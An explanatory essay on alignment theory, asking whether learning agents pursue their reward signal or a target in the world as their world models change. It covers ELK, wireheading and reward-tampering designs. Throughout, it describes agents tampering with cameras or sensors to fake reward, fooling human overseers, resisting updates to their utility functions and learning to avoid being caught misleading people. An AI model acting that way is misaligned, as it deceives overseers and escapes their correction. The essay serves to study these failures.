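A Bayesian agent with a fixed prior gives every pair of world model and reward function a starting weight. Evidence changes only these weights, not the hypotheses themselves, so the agent's hypothesis about the box never turns into a hypothesis about the camera.

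Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old world model takes 100 bits to describe and the new one takes 150. The agent then collects 80 bits of evidence for the new model, all from camera images of things unrelated to reward, so the new model's weight relative to the old one doubles 80 times.

| World model and source of reward | Total cost | Share of weight at the start | Share after the evidence |
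|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, box | 105 bits | nearly all | about 1 in 42 million |
| Old model, camera | 140 bits | about 1 in 34 billion | almost none |
| New model, box | 162 bits | almost none | 20% |
| New model, camera | 160 bits | almost none | 80% |

Within the new model, the camera hypothesis is four times as probable as the box hypothesis from the start. This does not affect the agent's behaviour while the new model has almost no weight. After about 55 bits of evidence, the new model with the camera hypothesis has as much weight as the old model with the box hypothesis, and soon afterwards the agent starts to pursue the camera's number. An agent can therefore change what it pursues because it has learned something about optics, even if its old hypothesis predicted every reward it received.

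Dreamer and similar agents don't keep a list of weighted hypotheses. Training adjusts Dreamer's reward predictor gradually, starting from its current settings. If the predictor already tracks the box, it may continue to do so for some time, even if a predictor trained from scratch in the new model would track the camera. The calculation shows which target simplicity favors in such an agent, but not how quickly the predictor would switch to that target or whether it would switch at all.

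### When the signal doesn't take over

The calculation assumes that the agent rescores its reward hypotheses in each new model. An agent that translates its old hypothesis into the new model doesn't rescore, so it doesn't matter whether a rival hypothesis would be shorter in the new vocabulary.

Such an agent could also carry its old odds into the new model and go on learning. The odds would then start at 34 billion to 1 in favour of the box. After the test with the paper, the 8-bit exception would reduce them only to 2²⁷ to 1, or about 134 million to 1.

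This reply is good if the translation is right, but a translation that only matches the two models' predictions can pick the camera, as it did when the paper never came off. The old odds are also hard to defend as a judgment about reward, because they were so high only while the agent knew nothing about cameras. Designers who want the agent to care about the box might not mind that, but an agent trying to predict its rewards as well as possible would have a reason to discard the old odds.

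If designers fix an agent's reward function after training, and the agent no longer learns from reward, further discoveries about cameras can't make a different reward function more probable. An agent that already wants something may even resist attempts to change what it wants. But the agent still has to translate its fixed reward function whenever its world model changes, so it can lose its target in other ways.

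Fixing the reward function also limits what the agent can do. On Hear This Idea, Cohen describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out its goal, so it must treat some of its observations, such as the score, as evidence about that goal. Those observations function as reward, whatever we call them, and the agent may be able to interfere with them. Cohen thinks many economically valuable tasks also require an agent to learn its goal from observations.

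Whether the agent shifts toward the reward signal or toward the target in the world also depends on which concepts it acquires. An agent that can describe only patterns of pixels might need 60 bits for "there is an apricot on the plate", which is a long list of images, but only 15 for "the light on the observer's button is on", which is a single bright spot. The odds are then 2⁴⁵ to 1 for the button. If the agent learns about physical objects, the descriptions might shrink to 6 bits for the apricot and 10 for the button, and the odds become 16 to 1 for the apricot. These numbers are invented too.

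An ontology change can therefore move an agent toward a target in the world as well as away from one. But an agent that understands both fruit and buttons can describe either hypothesis briefly, so neither has an overwhelming advantage. At odds of 16 to 1, the agent may well find a test worthwhile, and the result will support the button hypothesis.

In narrow tasks, the proximal hypothesis can remain hard to represent indefinitely, as it does for Cohen's chess program. The program would also have difficulty testing the hypothesis, because it can only move pieces. A general-purpose model may not have this protection, since it may learn about computers and scoring programs before it plays chess.

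### The direct translator and the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies a parallel problem that involves questions instead of rewards. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses a camera's footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI looks for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly. Some plans would produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows in cases like this.

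The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra network that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter's answers will also be truthful in hard cases.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. People might have just one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". A *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to locate the diamond and sets the human variable to match. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work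 out what a person who saw them would believe.

In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ if, for example, a robber steals the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

The direct translator does the same job as de Blanc's translation map φ. The human simulator resembles the proximal hypothesis, because a person's judgment is a link in the chain between the diamond and the training answers. The wrong reporter can fit the training data better, just as the camera hypothesis fits the result of the test with the paper better. If a person mislabels a training case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

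Christiano and colleagues accept that simplicity favours the direct translator when the predictor is small, because a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. They don't accept this for large predictors. The human simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, but the direct translator has to translate between the human's model and the predictor's, and the differences between them can grow.

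One example is counting the people in a room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, the count may be a fairly simple function of its variables. The function becomes more complicated if the predictor models molecules, and more complicated again with atoms and then fields. Eventually it may be more complicated than a simulated person. The human simulator doesn't become more complicated in this way because it uses only the actions and the video, whose format doesn't change.

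Cohen argued that the proximal hypothesis gets simpler, whereas here the distal one gets more complex. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physical world has finite complexity, so the complexity in their example can't rise without limit. They also don't think it very likely that an AI's concepts will differ from ours mainly in their physics. They worry more about messy internal structures that people wouldn't recognise as concepts, and they think large language models may already do some of their thinking with such structures.

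### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues have a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for any plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject the method if the breaker finds one. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but gives little indication of how often it would.

Some of the proposals try to improve the training answers. For instance, a person could operate the vault while trying to fool an observer, and then answer the questions themselves. Suppose people can think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator uses number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, and notices nothing. A reporter that simulated this observer would get the answer wrong, but one that simulated a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, would get it right. So these cases don't force the reporter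 to translate directly.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world, which would let them answer harder questions. But training a network to discover something may take far fewer resources than any process that leads people to understand it. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the resources needed by one that could also explain why.

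A more radical idea is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if a machine found it. Christiano and colleagues would like such a model to keep familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" while adding facts about, say, transistors. In the worst case, the best model has neither concept, and people would then have the same problem as an agent whose reward function refers to diamonds when its new physics has no such concept.

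If better answers aren't enough, training can penalise the reporter for how it computes them. The human simulator has to reason through a model of a human, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so a penalty on computation time might favour the direct translator. One counterexample is a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where just collecting the relevant conclusions could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than their earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out that cleverly chosen hard training questions would slow the human simulator enough for the penalty to work.

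The reporter could also be penalized for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so an honest reporter can answer early. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the robber takes it. The reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

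In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and the counterexamples to them. ARC awarded 32 prizes to proposals that got past every counterexample it had already listed. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly.

Suppose a robber takes one second to put up the fake screen, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps if there is a way to identify situations that are nearly the same.

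The natural test compares the predictor's internal states, which may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" barely changes the description but greatly changes what it describes. A penalty on jumps would then count against the direct translator.

The table below adds two ideas from the 2021 report and two from the contest:

| What training rewards | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
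|---|---|---|
| Failing when attached to a different predictor | Direct translation depends on the details of one predictor | Memorise the right predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Consistency across similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only where people could detect it | Work out which set of answers will look consistent to people |
| Answers that vary with hidden events | A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the videos are the same | Use the predictor's hidden state as a random number to choose a story that fits the video |
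| Answers that help another AI with its own task | True answers carry useful information | Hide a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |

### Where eliciting latent knowledge stands

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this reasoning into a theorem. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. Every training label is right, but the engineer would miss subtle bugs in other code. The theorem shows that if a training method doesn't favor any agent over another when both perform optimally on the training tasks, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's opinion instead of honestly reporting its own. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every optimal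 agent will predict the engineer's opinion.

The ambiguity is the same as in the magic box. A training method can escape the theorem if it favors some agents over others, for example simpler agents or agents whose internal workings look honest. Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the problem can arise without a difference in ontology. A difference in ontology makes it worse, because favoring simpler agents can then mean favoring the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues also ask what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model, which is the same difficulty that the happiness of ghosts raises.

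Evidence from current language models is mildly encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates what a model believes about a case from a large number of its responses, and tests how well the estimate predicts the model's other responses. For the best models, asking once for a probability gives over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance, but for weak models the stated probability is much less predictive.

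So capable models' stated probabilities mostly agree with their other behavior. But a human simulator could pass this test too, if all its responses reflected what a person would believe. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases that the model represents correctly but that a person with the same evidence would get wrong.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good each one is. In deployment, the developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any used in training. ARC's example of the hundred ways to hack a camera suggests that the model could instead learn to simulate a person who reasons flawlessly but still has only human concepts.

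The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to a different approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps the goal of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only seems to. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Normally, the predicted video shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera, but after tampering it shows one because of a screen. An algorithm that could explain how the predictor arrived at the video might detect this difference without identifying which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond, and so avoid the growing burden of direct translation.

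The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't worked out how to do this. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies how to explain networks at all. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm rather than a person would use it to estimate how the network behaves on average. ARC still presents this work as the most promising approach to the agenda of the 2021 report.

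*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* questions whether the explanations ARC seeks would cover the behaviour that matters. Secret scheming might not improve a model's performance in training, so a method that explains only what contributes to performance could miss it. A method that explains everything would waste capacity on irrelevant details. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier.

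Paul Christiano, who also returned to ARC in 2026, as its executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the behaviour of neural networks very likely has good explanations, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Christiano tries anyway because of a concern similar to the worry about reward channels. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but they may get a model that still seeks reward and only tries harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made this failure look more likely, though he is unsure whether scaling up current training would make models seek reward robustly.

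## Reward functions designed to survive a change of model

Designers could give the agent a goal function that scores the world as the agent's model describes it, instead of using the incoming reward signal as the goal and penalising the agent for seeking it. The function has to keep its target every time the agent revises its model.

### Utility computed from a learned model

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because the box lets it show itself the highest reward, 1, at every step. Suppose the agent would average a reward of 0.5 by leaving the box alone, and assume generously that it would average 1 in a world with no box. Trying to use the box is then better if the agent is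 more than two-thirds sure it exists. Researchers call this *self-delusion* or *wireheading*. The second name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres instead of eating.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a solution in how people think. Hibbard couldn't see the family dogs while writing, but the house was quiet, so Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. That judgment came from a mental model of the dogs. A film about happy dogs wouldn't have changed it, because people use films to update their models of make-believe worlds.

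Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It spends a training period learning a model of its environment, and picks the program *q* that best combines a short description with a good fit to *h*, its history of actions and observations. It then computes the utility of a history as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states. The sum is the average utility of what might really have happened, given everything the agent has done and seen.

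The agent's own actions have to be part of *h*. If *h* contained only observations, a faked view of a happy dog would count as much as a real one. But *h* also records that the agent switched on the delusion box, so the agent can work out that the view is not evidence about the dog.

Hibbard shows that this works in two toy environments. One has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which follow a fixed cycle except that *s* comes out wrong 1% of the time. The agent sees *s* and *v*, and scores a point whenever it guesses *r* correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees, but it would then gradually lose track of the cycle until its guesses were right only half the time, so it leaves its observations alone. This result depends on the agent needing information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing more by observing.

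Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to *r* by its name in the model. Instead they write a *specification*, which a recognition program later matches to something in the model. In the toy environment, the specification describes *r* as the variable the agent doesn't observe. For a real agent it might be "John Smith is healthy", with photographs and an address to identify John Smith.

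The recognition step assumes that exactly one thing in the learned model fits the specification. Hibbard acknowledges that there may be several matches or none, and that an agent without a match either fails or keeps learning to try to find one. Hibbard expects people who build agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write specifications that work.

When the model changes, the agent runs the recognition program again. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explicitly defines utility as a procedure that takes the agent's current model as input. The procedure stays the same, but what it picks out can change. If the agent in the toy environment discovers a fourth variable that it can't observe, its specification then fits two variables and doesn't favour the original one.

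Specifications do have an advantage, though, because they contain information that isn't in the agent's record of rewards. In the magic box example, the designers might supply pictures of the box and an instruction to use the number on it. If the agent's model has only one number, *n*, the program can only choose *n*. Once the agent distinguishes the display from the camera, the display fits the specification better. The agent can therefore acquire a distal target that its old model couldn't represent. But a photograph of the box might fit the pictures just as well as the box does.

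The agent may also have a reason to prevent these updates. In 2011 Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't replace its utility function, because it judges every replacement by the function it already has. This is reassuring if the function is right, but Hibbard later pointed out in a book that a function computed from an imperfect model only approximates what the designers want. Suppose the current function counts wax apricots as fruit. An update that excluded them would lower the agent's expected score under the current function, so the agent could expect a higher score if it deleted the instruction to update.

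Hibbard suggests, as one remedy, having a separate program that doesn't act on the world build an accurate model before the acting agent starts. He prefers a more elaborate design in which the agent also models how well its own past actions turned out, but warns that the full proposal is complex and likely to contain errors. Physicists also haven't settled the laws of physics, so nobody knows the right mathematical form for the agent's model.

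### A function of the state can still reward delusion

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. They split the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function *d*, which describes any interference with the agent's reward sensor. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent can't gain by changing *d* alone.

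The condition is necessary because the sensor is part of the world too. A utility function can take the whole state as input and return the sensor's reading, and an agent with this function will jam its sensor at the highest value. In the notation of the magic box, R(*b*, *c*) = *c* and R(*b*, *c*) = *b* are both functions of the state, so computing reward from a model of the world doesn't make the reward distal.

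Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that learns its utility function from reward, so they couldn't specify the right one in advance. For each outcome, their agent predicts both the reward it will observe and how much its designers would value the outcome, given its current beliefs about their wishes. It may take an action only if these predictions agree. Suppose a chess program hasn't yet learned the rules and assigns equal probability to a position being a win, a loss or neither. If it jams its sensor, it can be certain of observing the reward for a win, but it still gives the position only a one in three chance of being a win. The predictions disagree, so the program can't jam the sensor.

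This rule could also stop an agent from holding a piece of paper in front of the magic box's camera to find out what its reward depends on. If the agent already knows that the paper will change its reward, it is certain that it will observe the number on the paper, but not that its designers value that number. The rule then blocks the experiment that would favour the proximal hypothesis.

The rule doesn't supply the right hypothesis to begin with. Everitt and Hutter suggest setting the agent's initial beliefs about utility using a few situations in which the designers are sure the sensor is working properly. Two well-chosen situations were enough in their experiments, which had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. But this method can't distinguish a function that returns the sensor's reading from one that returns the true value, because the two always agree when the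 sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions of the sensor's reading may start with too little weight to cause trouble. They leave open how the agent would identify its target in a new ontology.

### Reward computed from beliefs

Hibbard had shown only that particular agents avoid delusion. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) gave a more general argument using causal diagrams. In their running example, an agent on a grid gets reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. It sees only nearby squares. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its camera lens.

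The diagram has nodes for the agent's actions, the state of the grid, the condition of the camera, the agent's observations and its rewards. Arrows show what influences what. If reward depends on observations, arrows lead from the agent's action to the camera, then to the observation, and then to the reward. The agent can get the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

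An earlier version of the paper describes *model-based rewards*, which replace the diagram's arrow from observation to reward with one from state to reward. The diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so the agent scores a plan by what it expects to be true if it carries out the plan. The camera can now affect reward only through the agent's later actions, since a clear view helps the agent find and push real diamonds. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its view informative and no longer has an incentive to tape pictures to the lens.

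Everitt and colleagues argue that such an agent has no reason to tamper with its beliefs either, because it chooses by its present beliefs about the future, not the beliefs it will have later. Suppose one square on the grid would make the agent believe that the goal area was full of diamonds. Before it steps on the square, the agent predicts that doing so won't move any diamonds, so it has no reason to step there.

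This answer depends on how programmers implement the reward. If they scored each plan by what the agent would believe at the end of it, the agent would step on the square. The answer also applies only to the agent as a whole. In some systems, one part learns the world model and another learns to act by practising inside that model. The part that acts can gain from any error that makes a plan look better than it is. Everitt and colleagues expect exploiting such errors to make agents ineffective more often than dangerous.

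The reward function also has to be able to read the agent's beliefs. In a learned model, a belief may be a list of numbers that gets its meaning from how the model uses it. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function returns the first number, an agent using the first model wants state 1. If the agent switches to the second model, it will want state 2, although its beliefs and reward function haven't changed. Further training could gradually have the same effect, as with Dreamer's latent state.

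An agent that takes changes to its world model into account when it plans may have a reason to keep its old model. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan as if they would always use their present model. These agents don't resist a new model, but they also don't try to preserve their target if the model changes. An agent that does anticipate changes could accept a better model if someone revised its reward function to match, but that requires a translation between the models.

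The earlier version of the paper suggests that people could keep training the reward function on the agent's internal states as those states change. This would help if people could supply cases where a diamond is present but no image shows it, or where an image shows a diamond that isn't there. Without such cases, each round of training could tie the reward function to beliefs about images instead of beliefs about diamonds. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent's model may have no clear boundary between its beliefs about diamonds and its beliefs about its camera.

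### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The diamond agent, which Arbital calls a *diamond maximiser*, is meant to have a goal so simple that the only problem left is locating it. Its designers might still not know what carbon atoms consist of, as a chemist in 1900 didn't, which Arbital calls the problem of *unknown substrate*. Designers today do know, but they probably couldn't identify the numbers in a trained network that represent a carbon atom, which is the problem of *unknown representation*.

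Neither would matter if the agent's model kept a known format. Arbital describes a hypothetical model that represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The reward function could count the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects, but this would stop working once the agent moved to nuclear physics and its model no longer contained type-6 objects.

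A practical agent would also need to describe the same thing at several levels. It might represent an aeroplane's wings as shapes when it studies flight, and as atoms when it does chemistry. Its reward function would have to recognise diamonds at whatever level the agent was using. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

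Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a principle for carrying values into a new theory, based on the rule that new scientific theories must "save the phenomena". Heliocentric astronomy, for example, still explains why the sun appears to rise and set each day. Similarly, a discovery about what things are made of should by default leave one's values in place. The agent looks for whatever plays the old concept's role in the new model. In the old model, carbon atoms explained why diamond is hard and why coal burns. In the new model, nuclei with six protons and the electrons around them explain the same facts, so the agent goes on valuing diamonds made of them.

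People sometimes need a similar rescue. Someone who learns that everything is made of atoms may feel that this leaves no room for love, or even for people. Arbital suggests that this person's desires are attached to the mind's usual representation of people and don't automatically transfer to a description in terms of atoms.

Designers could automate the rescue by describing the target's structure and having a program search every new model for things that fit, whatever the model calls them. Arbital's sketch describes a carbon atom in a diamond as six X, six Y and six Z, bound by shared X to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. Such a description can easily decide cases the designers never considered. If X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, the program will find only carbon-12. It will miss carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon, and carbon-14.

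Designers could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as the things that caused them. But the camera and the light also helped to cause the pictures, so this brings back the problem of distal content. Arbital adds that the agent should treat the boundaries of its target as a historical fact. Otherwise it might arrange for something easier to make than diamond to cause such pictures, and so change what counts as diamond. Arbital also describes a danger it credits to Paul Christiano, that a distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of the agent that the agent would consider the simulation the most probable cause of its pictures.

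How well a role picks out a target depends on how many of its relations don't involve the agent. Carbon has many such relations, since it bonds, burns and forms solids whether or not an agent observes it. The number *n* in the crude model of the magic box has almost none. Its role is to be the number that the agent reads and receives as reward, and in the finer model the number from the camera fits that role better than the number on the display.

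A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in that model, which the commenter considers a dead end. A real agent would have to learn a concept such as "programmer" from its perceptions, and the mechanism that found programmers the first time could find them again under new physics.

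This criticism of hand-written ontologies is fair. Alex Turner's proposal for an agent that wants diamonds relies on training instead. The criticism is less reassuring about reward, because if a mechanism couldn't determine from past rewards whether the display or the camera mattered, running it again won't settle the question. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

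### States defined by what an agent could observe

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* removes all of the model's vocabulary from the reward function. Kosoy starts with a problem that no agent could learn to solve. The world has two states, worth 0 and 1, which look exactly alike. One of the agent's two actions earns the reward and the other doesn't, but the agent can't learn which from its observations. If it starts out considering each action equally likely to be the right one, it can expect only half the available reward, however long it continues.

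Kosoy compares this to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything else. Valuing unseen things is usually less hopeless. If Alice in Dominica gives money to prevent malaria in Africa, she may never see the person she saves, but someone could check on that person.

The two states in the example differ only in their labels. Kosoy therefore defines an *instrumental state* as the probabilities of all the observations that could follow each possible series of actions. If two models agree on all these probabilities, they describe the same instrumental state, even if one model contains atoms and the other contains quantum fields. An *instrumental reward function* gives each instrumental state a number. It applies to every model that has the same actions and observations, so the agent doesn't have to translate it.

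The function must be continuous, and it must give an even mixture of two states the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a coin toss between them. The averaging condition excludes some goals that are easy to state. Suppose an agent can make only one check, of either the display or the camera, each of which reads 0 or 1. A coin toss between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two always agree, gives even odds of 0 or 1 on either check. So does a coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0), where they never agree. The two coin tosses are therefore the same instrumental state, so the agent can't value agreement between the display and the camera, though it could if it were able to check both.

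Kosoy's main theorem is that, for every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and a way to score its result so that the average score equals the reward for the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, together with a bounded score, defines an instrumental reward function.

The experiment can destroy what the agent wants. In one illustration, an agent that wants paperclips pulls levers on a closed box containing scrap metal and machinery. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but this sets the machinery moving chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent gets reward for paperclips it doesn't see, so it should open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but keep it closed most of the time to preserve the paperclips.

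Kosoy also proves a limit on how much reward an agent loses by having to learn, if it can't make irreversible mistakes and its experiments don't take too long on average. The agent alternates between acting on a hypothesis drawn from its current beliefs and running an experiment. For instance, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier.

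This kind of reward need not depend on the present signal. Suppose the experiment is to remove anything in front of the magic box's camera and then read the number. Holding up a piece of paper wouldn't change the result, so the agent would gain nothing by it. But reading the number the camera shows now is also an experiment. It defines a proximal reward, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one reward over the other.

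Designers who start with a reward function for one model still have to extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's map between models would respect the averaging condition. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to choose the extension whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program. That could favour the camera, because the program for reading it is shorter without the step of clearing the view.

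Even the right experiment wouldn't protect against sufficiently thorough tampering. Suppose the agent permanently replaces its camera feed with a simulation in which the display shows 1, and the simulation responds to every action exactly as the real world would. This is the same instrumental state as a world in which the display really shows 1, so it must earn the same reward. Reward in Kosoy's design therefore still depends on observations, though on what the agent could ever observe rather than what it observes now. In practice this is still a large improvement, because a perfect and permanent simulation is much harder to make than a paper sign.

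Kosoy also considers a broader class of functions that depend on the agent's history as well as the instrumental state. These could penalise an agent for having installed the simulation, as Hibbard's can. But any behaviour is optimal for some function in this class, so Kosoy considers the narrower class a better model of pursuing a goal.

The limit also appears when an agent must be destroyed to achieve its goal. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot's observations after its destruction are always the same, so is its instrumental state, and it can't prefer a world in which the person survives. Designers could allow unobservable rewards, but the agent might then face problems it can't learn to solve. Kosoy suggests that an advisor could supply the missing judgments, but leaves the proof to future work.

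### What each design holds fixed

| Design | What stays the same when the model changes | Target once the agent can distinguish the display from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's model-based utility | The procedure for recognising the target | The display, if the specification describes it well enough |
| Everitt and colleagues' model-based rewards | The rule that turns the agent's beliefs into reward | Whatever the relevant part of the belief now represents |
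| Arbital's diamond maximiser, applied to the box | A description of the target's role or structure | Whichever number fits that description better |
| Kosoy's instrumental rewards | The agent's possible actions and observations, and a function of them | The display, if the experiment includes clearing the view |

Only Kosoy's design doesn't need to find the target again in each new model, but it can't value differences that no experiment would reveal, and it needs the agent's actions and observations to stay the same. If someone installs a camera with a different output format, Kosoy's reward function no longer applies as written, whereas Hibbard's recognition program can still search the new model. For any of these designs to have a distal target, the designers must provide something that an undisturbed record of rewards doesn't contain, such as pictures of the box or an experiment that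 clears the camera's view.

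## Learned desires when the agent's concepts shift

An agent can come to want diamonds without considering what its reward depends on. If it has often received reward near diamonds, training may have made diamonds attractive to it, much as a few good meals make a restaurant attractive to a person. Such an agent has a value attached to a concept in a world model that keeps changing. When the model changes, the agent has no written goal function to translate and no list of reward hypotheses to rescore.

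### Two kinds of learning

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this situation for "brain-like AGI", a kind of artificial general intelligence that nobody has built. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it would run two learning algorithms at once, as he believes the brain does. One learns about the world and finds plans. The other adjusts the agent's desires to match a built-in reward function, which in humans makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your world model but not your desires, while enjoying a new activity gives you a desire to do it again.

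A toy version, with invented numbers, shows how the two can interact. Suppose the agent values a situation at

V = w₁*d* + w₂*s*,

where *d* is how strongly its diamond concept responds, from 0 to 1, and *s* is 1 if the reward signal is high and 0 if it isn't. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the agent's desires. After each reward *r*, each weight changes by a small fraction of (*r* − V) times the response of its own concept. (This is a one-step case of temporal-difference learning, which Byrnes gives as an example of the algorithm that updates desires.)

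At first the agent has no concept of a reward signal. Diamonds bring a reward of 1, so w₁ rises to 1. The agent then learns about the signal, which is high whenever it reaches a diamond. But V is already 1, so *r* − V is zero and w₂ stays at 0. Psychologists who study conditioning call this *blocking*. A desire for diamonds that forms early can prevent a desire for the signal from forming, even though the signal predicts reward equally well.

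Suppose the world model changes so that a real diamond activates the diamond concept at only 0.6. V drops to 0.6 while the reward is still 1, so both weights grow until V is 1 again, with w₁ at about 1.18 for diamonds and w₂ at about 0.29 for the signal. The agent now wants the signal a little for its own sake, although diamonds bring the same reward as before. If it then gets the signal a few times without a diamond, w₂ rises further, and with enough experience of both kinds, w₂ approaches 1 and w₁ approaches 0.

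Switching off desire updates before the world model changed would have kept w₂ at 0. But the agent would then value a real diamond at 0.6, and rewards could no longer correct its desires. If its revised concept responded more strongly to cubic zirconia, a common imitation, the agent would prefer the imitation.

### Updating too much or too little

Byrnes describes a dilemma of the same form and has no solution to it. If the agent's desires keep updating, they match the reward function more and more closely, including its errors. For example, an agent whose reward includes human approval could learn to want approval that it gets by kidnapping people's families. If the updates stop, the agent keeps its current desires, which may come to apply to the wrong things.

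Stopping training early reduces ordinary overfitting because a model tends to learn the simple, true pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that desires form in this order. The desire "don't get caught misleading people" may be no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and he expects an agent to learn it first because people are visibly annoyed when they catch the agent misleading them.

Stopping the learning only some of the time may work better, and Byrnes thinks human compassion is an example. On his account, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates when a face or voice shows that someone is present. At other times, when the evidence is poor, the detector stays active but its learning rate is zero. You can therefore feel sorry for someone far away, and compassion keeps its target because you don't unlearn the feeling when ignoring them does you no harm.

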